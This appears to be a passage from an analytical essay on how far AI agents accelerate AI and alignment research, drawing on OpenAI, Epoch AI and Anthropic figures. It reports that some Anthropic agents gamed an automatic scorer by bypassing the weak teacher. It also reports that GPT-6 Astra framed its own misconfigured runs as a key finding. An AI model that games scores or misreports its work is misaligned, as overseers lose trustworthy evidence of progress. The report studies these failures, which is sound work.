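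The 46 per cent figure measures delegation, because it counts only what the agent finished unaided. In the notation of the four tests, it is a version of A, the AI's score alone. A researcher who steers an agent past a mistake and gets an excellent result does not raise the figure. It could reach 100 per cent whether the researchers' own thinking improved, stayed the same or got worse.

The 46 per cent figure is the success rate on tasks that OpenAI's researchers chose to hand over, not the share of OpenAI's research that AI can do. Researchers presumably favour tasks they expect the agent to manage, and their choices change as they learn. Suppose agents succeed at 60 per cent of easy tasks and 20 per cent of hard ones. If the share of easy tasks that researchers hand over drops from four in five to half, the success rate falls from 52 to 40 per cent although the agents are just as good.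 The rise from 23 to 46 per cent may therefore understate the agents' improvement if researchers have started handing over harder tasks, and overstate it if they have learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at.

Grading is another difficulty. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier post from 6 September, explains that an AI classifier judged whether tasks had succeeded and that the analysis left out those with uncertain outcomes. This is a reasonable way to handle thousands of tasks, but it removes the ones where it is hard to tell whether the work was good, which are the ones that call for research judgment.

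The September post also reports that, over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once during more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. If the agents would otherwise have failed, people and agents complemented each other on real research work, since the person's corrections turned a failure into a success in less time than doing the whole task by hand. But some of those interventions may have been unnecessary, and researchers may have interfered with other tasks that the agent would have completed. OpenAI could test this by letting a random sample of tasks run to the end without help.

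By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human work in OpenAI's research organisation. Researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since records began in January 2025, though OpenAI points out that they also had much more compute. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to release a system. This division of labour resembles the one Licklider described. The records don't show that people do their share any better than before, and someone with three agents reporting back all day may have less time to think about each decision.

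A small change at OpenAI bears on independence between researchers. Several teams used to hold sessions to help colleagues fix broken experiments, but attendance has fallen, and one team has stopped holding them because people ask agents instead. This saves everyone time, but colleagues may also have used the sessions to ask why someone was running an experiment at all. An agent asked to fix an error will usually fix it without raising that question.

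### Where AI falls short on research tasks

Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing charts, and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met that standard on any task in November. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, although they score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

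The models showed more specific weaknesses on the research tasks. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which matters when a researcher asks a model to choose between its own draft and a person's.

In the previous round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then showed poor judgment by presenting these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

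A competent researcher would probably catch the mistake within minutes of looking at the raw output, but might miss it if they read only the write-up. At OpenAI, agents do 3.1 days of work for each human day, which leaves researchers less time to check raw output. In alignment, an AI might run hundreds of tests on another AI, and a faulty set-up could make a model seem unable to do something dangerous, which would be a much worse mistake than one that wastes an afternoon.

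These scores are for AI alone, so they are consistent with complementarity but don't demonstrate it. They also partly reflect the tastes of a single organisation, since Epoch deducted some points for things such as a cluttered chart. The scope for complementarity is also shrinking. Epoch dropped one basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and its staff now partly automate that step.

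### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

The most direct record of AI doing alignment research comes from an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026 on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model teaches a stronger one. The weaker model stands in for people who will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The score is the share of a gap that the training method recovers:

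(strong model taught by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model)

If the weak model gets 60 per cent of questions right and the strong model would get 80 with perfect teaching, a method that brings the strong model to 75 recovers three-quarters of the gap.

Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days trying to improve existing methods and recovered 23 per cent. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days, sharing their findings and submitting methods to an automatic scorer, and recovered 97 per cent. The difference is very large, though the comparison isn't quite even because nine agents working in parallel can make far more attempts than two people.

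The best method carried over well to new mathematics problems, recovering 94 per cent, but less well to coding, where it recovered 47 per cent. Anthropic also tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's normal training system and found no statistically significant improvement. The agents had found a method that worked very well for the models and data they were using, and the automatic score did not reward them for looking for a more general one.

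Some agents also tried to cheat. On one set of mathematics problems, an agent found that the most common answer was usually right, so it instructed the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the weak teacher. This raised the score without showing anything about how to supervise a stronger system. Anthropic's staff caught it because they knew what the score was supposed to measure.

People also chose the problem and devised the score. They gave each agent a different starting direction because agents without one tended to settle on similar ideas. This is still mostly delegation, and it is evidence that AI can do a well-specified piece of alignment research better than experts can in a similar time. It is much weaker evidence that AI can solve alignment problems that nobody has worked out how to score.

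### Whether safety research speeds up as much

METR's figure of 1.9 is for capabilities, and no company has published a comparable one for safety. Nobody has an index that measures annual progress in alignment. Without one, a company that can show its models are improving twice as fast can't show whether its understanding of how to control them is keeping up.

AI may speed up capabilities research more than alignment research if coding makes up a larger share of capabilities work. If half of capabilities research is coding and AI makes coding eight times as fast, capabilities research becomes 1.8 times as fast. If only a quarter of alignment research is coding, because more of it consists of working out what results mean, alignment research becomes 1.3 times as fast. These shares are invented, and some alignment teams write as much code as anyone. Their gain could be just as large, as Anthropic's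 experiment suggests, while conceptual work would gain least.

OpenAI hopes an automated researcher will help with alignment, but says it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". On the day OpenAI published its September figures, its chief scientist wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

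A company can slow capabilities down to let safety catch up, but OpenAI's records show that when it restricts only some models, the computing power can move to others. On 7 August, after signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run it. In the following week, models of that class received 59 per cent less computing power in the training work OpenAI analysed. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power, so the total hardly changed. Some of that work may have been useful for safety, but the published figures don't separate safety work from the rest.

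OpenAI could publish its existing measures separately for safety teams and everyone else. This would take little extra effort, because it already classifies agents' work by stage of research and estimates how often the agents succeed. If agents completed 46 per cent of the tasks from capabilities teams and 20 per cent of those from alignment teams, the gap would suggest that the tools favour capabilities, though it wouldn't measure whether anyone was thinking more clearly.
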